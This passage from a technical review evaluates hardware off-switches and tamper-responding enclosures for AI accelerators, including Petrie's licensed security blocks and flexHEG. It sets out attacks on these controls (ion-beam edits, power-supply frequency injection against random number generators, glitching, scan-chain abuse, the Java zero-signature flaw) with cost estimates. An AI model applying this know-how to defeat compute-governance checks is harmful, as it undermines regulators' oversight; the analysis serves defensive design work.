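*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret and its firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret can make a processor with outdated firmware look fully updated. The regulator in Petrie's scheme similarly relies on attestation to learn whether an owner has raised the minimum firmware version.

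### A smuggler, a company and a state

Firmware licensing would probably work best against smugglers. A stolen or diverted chip would stop working when its allowance ran out, and the buyer would have to deceive the regulator to get another licence. Most buyers of smuggled chips do not have the skill to develop a bypass, but they might be able to buy one, as viewers bought pirate television cards. If somebody sold a working software exploit or a small circuit to attach to the board, the scheme could quickly lose most of its value against smugglers.

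A large company could afford to develop a bypass itself, and an attack that needs $1,000 of equipment is within reach of almost any company. Deterrence would have to come mostly from the law and the threat of inspection. Petrie recommends unannounced inspections and, on future chips, packaging that shows if it has been tampered with. Surprise matters because an owner might be able to remove a circuit from the board before an expected visit, but could not undo an edit to the die. Licensing gives the regulator a useful penalty, since it can stop renewing the licences of a company it catches.

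Firmware licensing does little more than delay a state. A state has good reason to try attacking the software and the board before editing any silicon, because these attacks don't require it to recover the chip's layout and a failed attempt usually requires only a restart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board attack and a focused ion beam edit each cost $5 million to develop, and the state wants 10,000 working accelerators worth $30,000 each. If the board attack costs $100 a chip and ruins 1 per cent of them, the earlier formula gives about $900 per unlocked chip. If the ion beam edit costs $1,000 a chip and ruins 10 per cent, the figure is about $4,900. A software exploit that worked on every chip could cost almost nothing per chip.

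The delay may also be shorter than the time needed to develop a bypass. A state that expects to lose its licences can develop one on a few spare chips while the rest run normally. If it finishes before the regulator cuts it off, its data centres may lose very little computing time.

Petrie's later design, which spreads thousands of separate licence checks across the die, tries to remove these single points of failure.

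## An off-switch made of thousands of separate circuits

Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into an accelerator, and each block needs its own licence. Petrie wants the owner to have to defeat block after block without once damaging the chip. This would reverse the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one to work. Ansari considers Petrie's design the most detailed one for a hardware off-switch.

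### How a block works

Each block is a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless someone keeps renewing permission. Petrie chose this design because the authority cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building.

Every block goes through the nonce exchange separately. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces for the owner to pass on, and later deliver each licence to its block. If the licence's signature and nonce are correct, the block adds a specified amount to its usage allowance. The block subtracts one from the allowance each time it performs its operation, and stops performing it when the allowance reaches zero.

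The blocked operation is a small part of the accelerator's ordinary work. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks could handle part of an addition. Petrie suggests placing the transistors that do this work next to those that check the licence, so that editing the check risks breaking the work too.

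The circuits that collect nonces and deliver licences need little protection, because the blocks' security does not depend on anything outside them. But the nonces have to leave the data centre, and its operator cannot tell whether these random-looking numbers contain stolen data. Petrie estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip per renewal. With daily renewals, 10,000 chips would send out about 37 gigabytes a year.

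A nonce in the main design contains nothing that identifies its chip. An owner could therefore request licences for declared chips and use them on smuggled ones. The authority would control how many chips run at a time, but not which ones.

An owner could also hoard allowance by feeding a block one licence after another and then keeping the chip switched on, because the newer design sets no upper limit on the allowance. Saving up the licences themselves is harder than in Petrie's firmware scheme because each one fits only one nonce. A cap on the allowance would prevent this hoarding and take very little extra logic.

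### The size of a block

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) describes a processor of 8,958 gates that does the necessary arithmetic. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator adds fewer than a hundred gates. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

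Such a small circuit is slow, but the check doesn't need to be fast. Wenger and Hutter's processor takes 285,000 clock cycles for the main calculation, and checking a signature takes about two such calculations. At 100 million cycles a second, the check would take about 6 milliseconds.

Their processor uses a 163-bit curve, however, which gives only about 80 bits of security (a forger would need roughly 2<sup>80</sup> steps). American federal standards have required at least 112 bits since 2014. A similar processor for a 192-bit curve needs about 11,700 gates and still falls short of the standard, so a block built today would have to be somewhat larger than Petrie's estimate. The extra area is justified because anyone who worked out the authority's private key could unlock every chip without a laboratory.

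### The chance of reusing a licence

An old licence works again only if a block happens to repeat an old nonce. To estimate the chance, Petrie counts the licences that the authority might issue over five years. The stated inputs are 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day:

10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

The paper prints 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, ten times as many, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. With the stated inputs, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is

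3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−26</sup>,

compared with the paper's 10<sup>−25</sup>. The mistake makes no practical difference. An owner could restart chips over and over to get new nonces, but even if all billion blocks produced a new one every second for a year, the chance of a single match would be about one in three billion. One match would also unlock only one block until its allowance ran out.

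All of this depends on the nonces being random.

### What an owner gains by reading the chip

In the main design, a block holds only a public key, so an owner who reads it learns where to make an edit but gets no secret to copy. Read attacks alone therefore don't unlock any accelerators, and the owner has to edit every one.

The authority cannot replace a hardwired public key in chips already sold, even if somebody steals the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, which limits the damage from a theft. Since the factory's masks set a hardwired key, each batch would need at least one mask of its own.

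Petrie also outlines blocks that do not rely on random numbers or public-key cryptography, and proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the rest. These alternative blocks store secrets or counts in antifuses, which changes what an attacker can do.

The first alternative replaces the random nonce with the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used. Petrie expects several blocks to share the external high-voltage source that writes the count, and concedes that this source may be vulnerable. An owner who disabled the source could reuse old licences on all the blocks at once, unless each block checked that its count had changed before adding to the allowance. With that check, the owner would have to make the blocks misread their antifuses, as Cullen did with the RP2350.

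The second alternative uses symmetric keys, and Petrie recommends a different one for each block. Imaging the antifuses would then be pointless, because it destroys the only chip the keys work on. Reading the keys from a working chip is a greater threat. Krachenfels and colleagues estimated that reading a masked key from an older FPGA would cost $325. At that price, reading 1,000 keys would cost $325,000 per accelerator. The chip would be undamaged, and its owner could license it indefinitely. However, nobody has demonstrated such a reading on a chip as advanced as the H100.

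Petrie's area estimate for this variant must also be wrong. It gives 20 square micrometres for a protected encryption circuit on a 40-nanometre process, which is room for a few dozen simple gates. Even the smallest published circuits for this cipher need more than a thousand gates. The true area is probably still small enough to be practical.

The third alternative uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each licence request names 50 of them, and the licence must contain those bits. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An owner who had recorded all of those bits would know about 25 of the 50 in a new request and would have to guess the other 25. At one guess a second, trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations would take about a year.

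That calculation assumes the owner has to keep answering the same request. If restarting the chip produces a new one, some requests will happen to contain more of the known bits. For each bit, the owner has a one-half chance of knowing it and otherwise a one-half chance of guessing it, so the chance of getting all 50 right is

(3/4)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 5.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

The owner would then need about 1.8 million tries on average, or 20 days at one try per second. The owner could test guesses on all the blocks on a chip at the same time. The designer could fix this by requiring more bits or a longer delay after each restart.

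| Type of licence or counter | What a read attack gains | What an edit attack has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence recorded in eFuses | Nothing that can forge a licence | Disable one check or the halting mechanism |
| Blocks with a public key and random nonces | Nothing that can forge a licence | Bypass every block the owner needs |
| Blocks with a public key and an antifuse count | Nothing, since the count is not secret | Bypass the blocks, or disable the voltage source they share |
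| Blocks with symmetric keys | Licences for every block that uses the key | Bypass every block the owner needs |
| Blocks with a large shared secret | Licences for that block | Bypass every block the owner needs |
| Single usage counter with signed reports | The signing key, which can forge reports | Cut the signal that advances the counter |

Petrie suggests that later versions of the blocks could also sign a record of the work they allow. Each block would then need a private key, which would again give attackers a reason to read the chip.

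### The price of a thousand edits

Unlocking 10,000 accelerators would cost an owner $10 million if each chip needed one edit at $1,000, the estimate from the online dispute over the H100.

Now suppose each chip has 1,000 blocks, and bypassing a block takes one edit and one hour on a focused ion beam (FIB) that rents for $200 an hour. That rate is reasonable for a general-purpose instrument. Clemson University's *Billing Rates* list $175 an hour for industry, and University of Florida's *Equipment Rates* list $265.70 for outside customers, falling to $69 after the first eight hours. Bypassing every block on one chip would cost $200,000 and occupy an instrument for six weeks of continuous use. Doing this to 10,000 chips would cost $2 billion and take 10 million hours, or about 1,140 machine-years.

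Two billion dollars is twice the budget of the clandestine project that Petrie treats as the main threat, and nearly seven times the value of the chips at the $30,000 each assumed earlier. A smuggler would do better to buy other chips, but a state that cannot buy any might still consider the attack.

If edits fail independently, and each succeeds with probability *q*, then all *n* edits on a chip succeed with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 edits,

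0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.00004 and 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

At a success rate of 99 per cent per edit, about 4 chips in 100,000 survive, so the owner would ruin some 23,000 accelerators for each one unlocked. At 99.9 per cent, 37 per cent survive. The laboratory would need a rate of 99.93 per cent to unlock half the chips.

The table varies the number of edits and the time each one takes. The costs are for laboratory work on 10,000 chips and leave out the chips that break.

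| Edits per chip | Time per edit | Cost per chip | Total cost | Machine-years | Chips surviving at 99% per edit | Chips surviving at 99.9% per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | $1,000 | $10 million | 1.1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 hour | $20,000 | $200 million | 114 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | $33,000 | $333 million | 190 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | $200,000 | $2 billion | 1,140 | 0.004% | 37% |
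| 10,000 | 1 hour | $2 million | $20 billion | 11,400 | Almost none | 0.005% |

The fourth row at 99.9 per cent comes to about $600,000 per unlocked accelerator, including breakage. This falls to about $400,000 if the laboratory notices at once when a chip breaks and stops working on it. Laboratory time costs far more than the broken chips here, whereas for a single edit the broken chips probably cost more.

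A state could spend less by buying its own instruments. It would need about 570 to finish in two years. If each instrument cost $1 million and needed five operators, each paid $100,000 a year, to run day and night (all invented figures), the total would be about $1.1 billion. The state would also need to find or train nearly 3,000 operators.

The published evidence on success rates is old. Niles and Kee (2010), in *Success! Case Studies of 90+% Yield for 65nm/40nm Full-Thickness Backside Circuit Edit*, reported that more than 90 per cent of their edits through the back of chips worked. If each edit had a 90 per cent chance of working, a chip that needed 50 edits would have all of them succeed only about once in 200 attempts. But a laboratory repeating one well-practised edit thousands of times should do better than one making a different correction for each customer.

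Scattered blocks also make the preparation riskier. To make a single edit, the owner can thin a small patch of silicon over the target. If the blocks are spread across the chip, the owner has to thin most of the die or open a thousand pits, and the chip must still dissipate 700 watts of heat afterwards.

Petrie proposes giving the blocks several different physical layouts. The owner would have to develop several edits instead of one, but could reuse them on every chip of the design, because all of the chips would have the same mixture of layouts. The proposal therefore mainly increases the one-off work of developing edits, unless some layouts are also slower or riskier to edit.

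### How many blocks the owner must defeat

Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must bypass every block, and in another that bypassing most of them would be enough. The right number depends on which blocks the chip can work without.

Modern accelerators can run with some of their processing units disabled. The H100's die has 144 units, and Nvidia sells its fastest version with 132 switched on, partly so that it can use dies with a few faulty units. An owner could likewise leave some units locked and run the rest.

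Suppose a chip has 100 units with ten blocks each, and a failed edit disables only its own unit. If each edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a unit has a 90 per cent chance of working, since 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90. An average chip would therefore keep about 90 working units. If any failed edit ruined the whole chip, only 4 chips in 100,000 would survive. The laboratory work would still cost $200,000 per chip, but the problem of broken chips would mostly disappear.

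The designer can prevent this by putting many of the blocks in parts the whole chip depends on, such as the memory controllers and the network that connects the units.

Failures may also cluster on particular chips, which helps the attacker. If faulty preparation ruins every edit on one chip in ten, while edits on the other nine succeed 99.99 per cent of the time, the average success rate per edit is only 90 per cent. The laboratory still unlocks 81 per cent of the chips. The average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many chips would survive.

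### Attacks that reach every block at once

The calculations above assume that the owner has to attack each block separately. If the blocks share a weakness, exploiting it on a thousand of them could cost no more than exploiting it on one.

The random number generators may have such a weakness. Petrie would build them from ring oscillators, whose timing varies slightly at random. *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators* (Markettos and Moore, 2009) showed that adding a signal to a chip's power supply can synchronize such oscillators and remove most of the randomness. On a security microcontroller of a type used in cash machines, the attack reduced the number of possible values of a 64-bit key from 2<sup>64</sup> to about 3,300. The chip had an anti-probing coating and tamper detection, but it kept working normally and detected no fault. The added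 components cost tens of dollars.

By the same method, a 128-bit nonce from that microcontroller would have roughly 2 million possible values. An owner of 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each receives 10 million licences in every round of renewals. If the values were about equally likely, one round would give the owner a licence for nearly every value. Because every block has the same public key, those licences would work on any block of any chip for as long as the owner kept up the disturbance.

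Petrie's defence is to combine several sources of randomness. That helps only if the sources fail independently, and *Electromagnetic Attacks on Ring Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generator* (Bayon, Bossuet and colleagues, 2012) describes using an electromagnetic field to lock a generator that had fifty ring oscillators. It would be safer to combine the random number with an antifuse count, so that the nonce changes even if the oscillators' output doesn't. The authority could also test incoming nonces for patterns. Nobody seems to have tried either attack on an AI accelerator, whose power supply is very different from a microcontroller's.

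An attacker using glitches may not need to make all the circuits fail together. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate circuits, and that random timing would keep them from failing at the same moment. But a block that wrongly accepts a licence stays open until its allowance runs out, so the owner can keep trying on the others, and a failed glitch usually wastes only a moment. If each try opens each remaining block with a probability of 1 per cent, opening all 1,000 takes about 750 tries on average. Opening 10,000 takes about 980, so ten times as many blocks would add only about 30 per cent to the work.

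To prevent this, Petrie recommends a detector that resets the allowance whenever it senses a glitch, so that each detected attempt wipes out the owner's progress. The detectors have to be good, though, because identical detectors in every block would miss the same attacks. The RP2350's detectors missed several kinds of attack.

Blocks also share wiring. Manufacturers usually link a chip's registers into long chains so that test equipment can set and read them. If the allowance registers belong to these chains, an owner who reactivates the test mode could fill every allowance at once. The shared reset signal creates a similar risk, since a block whose allowance never resets to zero may start with whatever number its register holds. Leaving the blocks out of the test chains and giving each its own reset circuit would avoid both problems, but would make it harder for the factory to find faulty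 blocks.

A design flaw could open every block with no physical attack at all. Feisty Duck's *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check* describes one in the programming language Java, which used the same signature scheme as Petrie's main design. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. To check it, the software takes a hash *z* of the message, computes

*z*/*s* and *r*/*s*,

and multiplies two points on a curve by the results. It accepts the signature if the first coordinate of their sum equals *r*. The standard requires the software to reject zeros first, but Java's new version omitted that step. With *r* = *s* = 0, every quantity in the calculation came out as zero, and zero equals zero, so Java accepted the blank signature for any message.

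Oracle, the company behind Java, fixed the flaw with an update in April 2022, but nobody can update a hardwired circuit. According to the researcher Neil Madden, a public set of test cases would have caught the mistake, so a chip designer has no excuse for repeating it. Less familiar mistakes are harder to rule out, so mixing several kinds of block is a good precaution. A flaw in one of ten kinds would open only a tenth of the blocks. But each kind needs its own design and testing, and a fault in any of them could lock out a paying customer.

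The number of blocks is a problem for honest users as well as attackers. A cluster of 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each has to renew 10 million allowances. If one renewal in a million failed, ten would fail each time, and the chips would need a way to retry before those blocks' allowances ran out.

### Routing the work around the blocks

An owner might also rewrite the software so that it uses only parts of the chip that no block controls. Such a program would be a class break, since the owner could copy it to every accelerator at no cost. Petrie proposes inspecting the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for calculations and data.

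A simulation of Nvidia's older A100 accelerator shows how uneven that control could be. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) tested ways to slow AI work by restricting parts of the memory system. They measured the effects on prefill, when a language model reads the prompt, and decode, when it writes the answer. Multiplying the delay of the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip, by eight cut decode performance by 80 per cent but hardly affected prefill. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut prefill performance but hardly affected decode.

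If a block controlled only one of these resources, the owner could still run one kind of work at nearly full speed. The designer therefore has to test the blocks against many kinds of AI work, including programs the owner writes to avoid them. Even a bypass that halves the chip's speed would be useful to an owner whose chip would otherwise do nothing.

Ma and Forzani's results could help a designer decide where to put the blocks. However, their own proposal does not address an owner who alters the chip with an ion beam, because they assume that nobody can change its circuits.

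### Whether 40,000 transistors are enough

Ansari writes that the transistor budget "appears tight". Smart cards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist power analysis and glitching, and Petrie's count of 40,000 transistors covers little more than a compact signature checker. Ansari names three likely additions: glitch detectors, random masking, and cryptography that takes the same time whatever the data.

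The objection is strongest for glitch detectors, which every kind of block needs. It is weaker for masking and constant timing, which protect secrets. The main design has no secrets, so these two matter mostly for blocks with symmetric keys.

The design could also accommodate larger blocks. If the defences made every block ten times as big, 1,000 blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the H100's transistors, and 10,000 would take up 5 per cent. A chip maker would probably resist 5 per cent but could easily accept 0.5 per cent. Fewer, better-protected blocks seem wiser than many simple ones, because extra blocks do little against glitching and nothing against a shared flaw, provided an attacker would still have to edit several hundred.

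Ansari also objects that the blocks spread across the chip are all exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. For international verification, Ansari prefers a governance processor in a sealed enclosure, though that concentrates the protection in one place.

### The lack of a prototype

Petrie's paper reports no prototype, and no public one appears to exist. Ma and Forzani said in July 2026 that enforcement mechanisms for AI chips were still mostly policy proposals rather than designs someone could build.

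The closest work to such an off-switch is a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote a single kill-switch module in the code that chip designers use and verified it in two small graphics processor designs. It correctly accepted genuine commands and rejected replayed ones. The check took about 1,376 clock cycles, and the module would take up less than a millionth of a large processor's area. But the module switches the chip off only when it receives a command, so an owner could block the command. It also stores a secret key, and because it is a single module, an attacker might need only one edit to disable it.

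The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a working off-switch whose code anyone can inspect. This off-switch is software that runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, and the institute acknowledges that the software would need protection against certain hardware attacks before anyone could rely on it.

A chip maker could build a prototype without making a complete accelerator, by putting a few hundred blocks on a small test chip made with a current process. Several failure-analysis laboratories could then measure how long an edit takes and how often it works, and try to disturb all the blocks at once through the power supply. The edit measurements would replace the two most important guesses in the cost calculation. The power-supply tests would show whether an attacker could avoid editing the blocks individually, which would make that calculation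 irrelevant.

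## Sealed enclosures, from bank security modules to AI accelerators

An attacker has to reach an accelerator's chip before disturbing its power supply or putting its die under an ion beam. A tamper-responding enclosure is a sealed box that detects an intrusion and erases secrets or disables the device before the attacker can use it. Unlike a logic-only feature, it needs sensors, special packaging and usually a battery. Banks have used such boxes for decades, which provides some evidence of how well they work.

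### IBM's security modules

A hardware security module is a small, heavily protected computer that holds a bank's cryptographic keys and checks customers' PINs. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes how the protection developed. In early models, opening the lid cut the power to the key memory and erased the keys. But attackers could cut through the casing, and a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and copy the keys on the next. Manufacturers then set the electronics in hard epoxy, but a patient attacker could scrape it away with a knife and probe a working chip.

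To detect the scraping, IBM in the mid-1980s wound thin wire through the epoxy, so that cutting would break the wire and trigger the erasure. An attacker could still erode the epoxy slowly, expose the wires intact and bypass them. IBM introduced a better version in August 1997 with the 4758, a plug-in card for servers. Four overlapping zigzag conductors ran through a plastic sheet, and a chemically similar material surrounded the sheet, so an attacker cutting into the card would have trouble even finding the conductors.

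The card also had environmental sensors. According to Tech Monitor, IBM claimed that the card erased its secrets whenever it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold. Detecting cold matters because chilled memory holds data longer without power. Below about −20°C, some memory chips keep their contents for several seconds, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen they keep them for minutes. An attacker could therefore freeze the module, cut the power and break in before the keys faded. Keys can also leave a permanent trace. After one module had held the same master keys for years, about 90 per cent of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values at power-up.

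### What the top FIPS 140 level tests

In November 1998 the 4758 became the first device to reach level 4, the highest in the American FIPS 140 standard. The current version is FIPS 140-3, which NIST, the US standards agency, published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Laboratories licensed by the US government do the testing, and one of them, atsec, summarises the physical requirements in its *FIPS 140 3 overview* (2019).

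| Level | Physical security |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering or enclosure that shows evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, covers and doors that detect and respond to tampering, protection from direct probing, and protection against or testing under abnormal conditions |
| 4 | An envelope that detects and responds to tampering, protection against abnormal conditions, and protection against induced faults |

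At level 3, tamper detection and response may cover only the lid and doors. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that level 4 extends them to the entire enclosure. A level 4 module must also stay secure when someone pushes its temperature or voltage outside the normal range, and resist glitching.

The difference between the top two levels is large. IBM also sold a version of the 4758 with weaker tamper detection, which earned only level 3, and Anderson found that experts could often attack level 3 devices easily. But even level 4 is a standard for protecting secrets, and it requires a device to respond to tampering by erasing them, so a level 4 certificate would not show that an enclosure can stop an accelerator from computing.

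### Logical and physical breaks

Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They mentioned in a footnote that an older IBM coprocessor had been broken, but did not explain how.

The known break of the 4758 was logical. Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found flaws in the commands that IBM's banking software accepted. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the card leak PINs or keys, without touching the membrane. Most of the flaws came from keeping the software compatible with older devices. Anderson's group tried hard to attack the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 but never worked out how to attack its hardware.

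Physical attacks have defeated cheaper enclosures. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) cites researchers who used needles to get past the tamper protection of two payment terminals and capture card details and PINs. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose a live, battery-powered chip in a commercial security device, which showed that wires in epoxy are not enough to protect a chip.

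Staat and colleagues knew of no successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art security module. This is good evidence that such modules stop criminals and university researchers, but weaker evidence that they stop states, which do not publish their successes. Few outsiders can judge the modules because manufacturers keep the designs secret. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but found it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device.

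### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would put an AI accelerator inside an enclosure of this kind. A separate chip, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the accelerator, observe its work and check it against a set of rules. The enclosure would stop the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor or feeding it false measurements.

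In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The interlock can read and block this traffic, and it encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure so that only approved accelerators can use it. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the interlock into the network controller, which already handles traffic between servers and which another company could replace without redesigning the accelerator.

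One possible rule is a limit on the total number of operations in a training run. Each accelerator does only part of the work, so the guarantee processors have to combine their counts. A single running total would count some work twice. If accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, A would receive a total of 3,000 and add it to its own 2,000. Each guarantee processor instead keeps a separate count for every accelerator whose work has influenced its data, and attaches the list to everything it sends. The receiver keeps the higher count for each accelerator. For a million accelerators, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes they normally exchange.

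The rules can change after the hardware is in service. An update would take effect only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it, so no single government could impose new limits. However, the 4758 leaked keys because it executed a sequence of permitted commands, and a guarantee processor that accepts updates and interprets complicated workloads will have far more places for such a mistake than a hardwired licence check. An update can repair a mistake in the guarantee processor, though, whereas a mistake in a hardwired circuit is permanent.

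### Where to draw the boundary

The enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. A small enclosure has few places for flaws, and tampering inside a chip-sized one would probably take an ion beam. But data has to leave a small enclosure more often, and the interlock has to encrypt that data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic over its fast links to neighbouring accelerators would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of its computing power, compared with 0.5 per cent for the slower connection towards the wider network. An enclosure around the whole rack keeps the fast links inside, so they need no encryption.

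Large enclosures are also quicker to design because they can follow standard rack dimensions and need not fit closely around one model of chip. However, one successful breach then frees many accelerators. If a breach cost $500,000 in labour and equipment (an invented figure), an attacker would spend that much per accelerator if each had its own enclosure, but only about $7,000 per accelerator if one enclosure held a rack of 72.

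A bigger enclosure does not reduce breakage per freed accelerator in the same way. If a failed breach destroys everything inside, the attacker loses more accelerators in each failure but also frees more in each success. The average number destroyed for each one freed stays at (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a breach succeeds.

In the extreme case, the whole data centre serves as the enclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes roughly this approach, with guards and inspectors who check that devices are installed and wired correctly but need not examine the silicon in depth.

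### Ways to sense an intrusion

The established method is a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (how much electric charge it stores), which changes if someone cuts or moves the wires. The wire shields on smart-card chips work on the same principle. A mesh can respond in about a millisecond, but it is brittle and hard to manufacture, and nobody can open and reseal it for repairs.

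A chip inside the enclosure can also derive a key from the wall. It measures small electrical variations in the mesh and computes the key from them, much as a PUF does with transistors. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements and destroys the key even if the power is off, so no battery is needed. However, computing the key may take seconds, so an attacker might finish the attack before the chip next checks the wall. The key also has to pass through ordinary registers when the chip uses it, and an attacker might read it there with a laser. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those registers without first destroying the mesh.

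Radio waves can be used to monitor a large, irregular space. Two antennas inside a metal case exchange a signal that reflects off every surface on the way, so a new object changes the reflections.

| Method | What it measures | Time to respond | Works without power | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored mesh | Resistance or capacitance of wires in the wall | About a millisecond | No | Fitting it around openings, and repairs |
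| Key derived from the wall | Electrical differences unique to each wall | Seconds | Yes | The key is exposed while in use |
| Radio | Reflections inside the case | 0.25 to 0.7 seconds in tests | No | Blind spots and moving parts |

Some tamper sensing works without an enclosure. Electrical measurements of an FPGA's power wiring revealed added components and even polishing of the chip's package, according to work cited in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025).

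### The Anti-Tamper Radio experiments

Staat and colleagues tested radio sensing with a robot that lowered needles through holes in the lid of a metal case. They measured the signal at 500 frequencies and compared it with a reference taken before any tampering. If *H*<sub>0</sub> is the original strength at one frequency and *H* is the strength now, the difference is

*d* = 1 − 2*HH*<sub>0</sub>/(*H*² + *H*<sub>0</sub>²).

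This is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the signal has halved, and it approaches 1 for very large changes. The system averages it over all frequencies and raises the alarm when the average passes a threshold.

In an empty box, the system reliably detected needles only 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres inside. Detection was harder in a working server because its fans moved and its temperature changed with the load. The team first recorded 300 measurements under varying load and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. It then probed the server repeatedly for ten days with a needle 1 millimetre thick, inserted 40 millimetres deep.

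The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions when it used a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 when it used radio chips that cost less than $5 each. In both cases the team set the threshold so that no untampered measurement caused an alarm. The 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Covering the rest of the server would require more antennas, and the system is also less sensitive close to the walls. The team did not test tools made of plastic or other materials that radio waves pass through.

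That first system used 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which regulators might not allow. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tried using only 20 megahertz, about as much as a basic Wi-Fi channel. In a desktop computer with 250 needle positions, measurements over the full bandwidth detected every needle 0.3 millimetres thick inserted 20 millimetres deep. Measurements over 20 megahertz missed 77 per cent of them in one test.

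The team then added a panel of 64 small reflectors. Software can switch each reflector between two states to change how the waves travel. The panel helped most when a fan was running. With the reflectors set at random and the threshold chosen while the fan was off, switching the fan on caused false alarms in 83 per cent of untampered measurements. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 per cent of the needles. When the team searched for a reflector setting that minimised the fan's effect, false alarms fell to 2.4 per cent and missed needles to 20 per cent.

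The reflectors also make the system harder to deceive. An attacker with a replica of the computer could learn how a needle changes the signal and transmit another signal to cancel the change. If the reflectors are in a secret random setting, the attacker does not know what to cancel. With such a setting, the system missed fewer than 10 per cent of needles at the best frequencies, even when the cancelling signal was used.

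The missed needles may matter less for AI chips than they seem to, because an owner who wants to edit a die has to open the case and take the chip out, which changes the radio signal far more than a thin needle does. A needle is a good model for tapping a wire on a circuit board, but its main danger here is that it could reach the alarm itself. Both experiments kept the measuring equipment outside the case, so neither shows whether a self-contained system could protect its own wiring.

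### Erasing secrets and disabling the chip

Erasing the keys in a bank's security module makes the module useless to a thief, because the thief wants the keys and a blank card is worth little. IBM's *4767 PCIe Installation* warns that the 4767 card cannot operate at all without its device key.

An accelerator is different because its value lies in the silicon. Erasing its memory on intrusion would protect a company's AI model from theft, and erasing a signing key would stop the owner from forging usage reports. But the arithmetic circuits would still work, so the owner could discard the guarantee processor, mount the accelerator on a new board and run it without limits.

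An enclosure could make the accelerator depend on a secret, such as a key derived from the enclosure's wall that decrypts the firmware the accelerator needs to run. But the firmware is the same for every chip of the same model, so a state that obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it to restart all of them.

Petrie and Aarne therefore argue that enforcing limits on future use requires the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently when it detects tampering. The options they discuss include damaging the chip electrically, writing antifuses on the die that stop the chip from working, and destroying it physically. Antifuses must be designed into the chip, so they cannot protect accelerators already sold. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, argued that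 physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasure, but acknowledged that it would require permits, safety training and special transport rules.

Whether an enclosure needs to disable the accelerator when breached depends on what the owner is willing to do openly. Evidence of tampering may be enough to deter a state that wants to appear compliant, in which case the enclosure needs no destructive mechanism. Evidence would not deter a state that has abandoned the agreement, but disabling the accelerator would at least make failed attempts expensive. If half the state's breaches failed, it would lose one accelerator for every one it freed.

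The path from the sensor to the response also needs protection, and some early smart-card shields left it unprotected. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable them all by attacking a single point.

### Heat, repairs, false alarms and batteries

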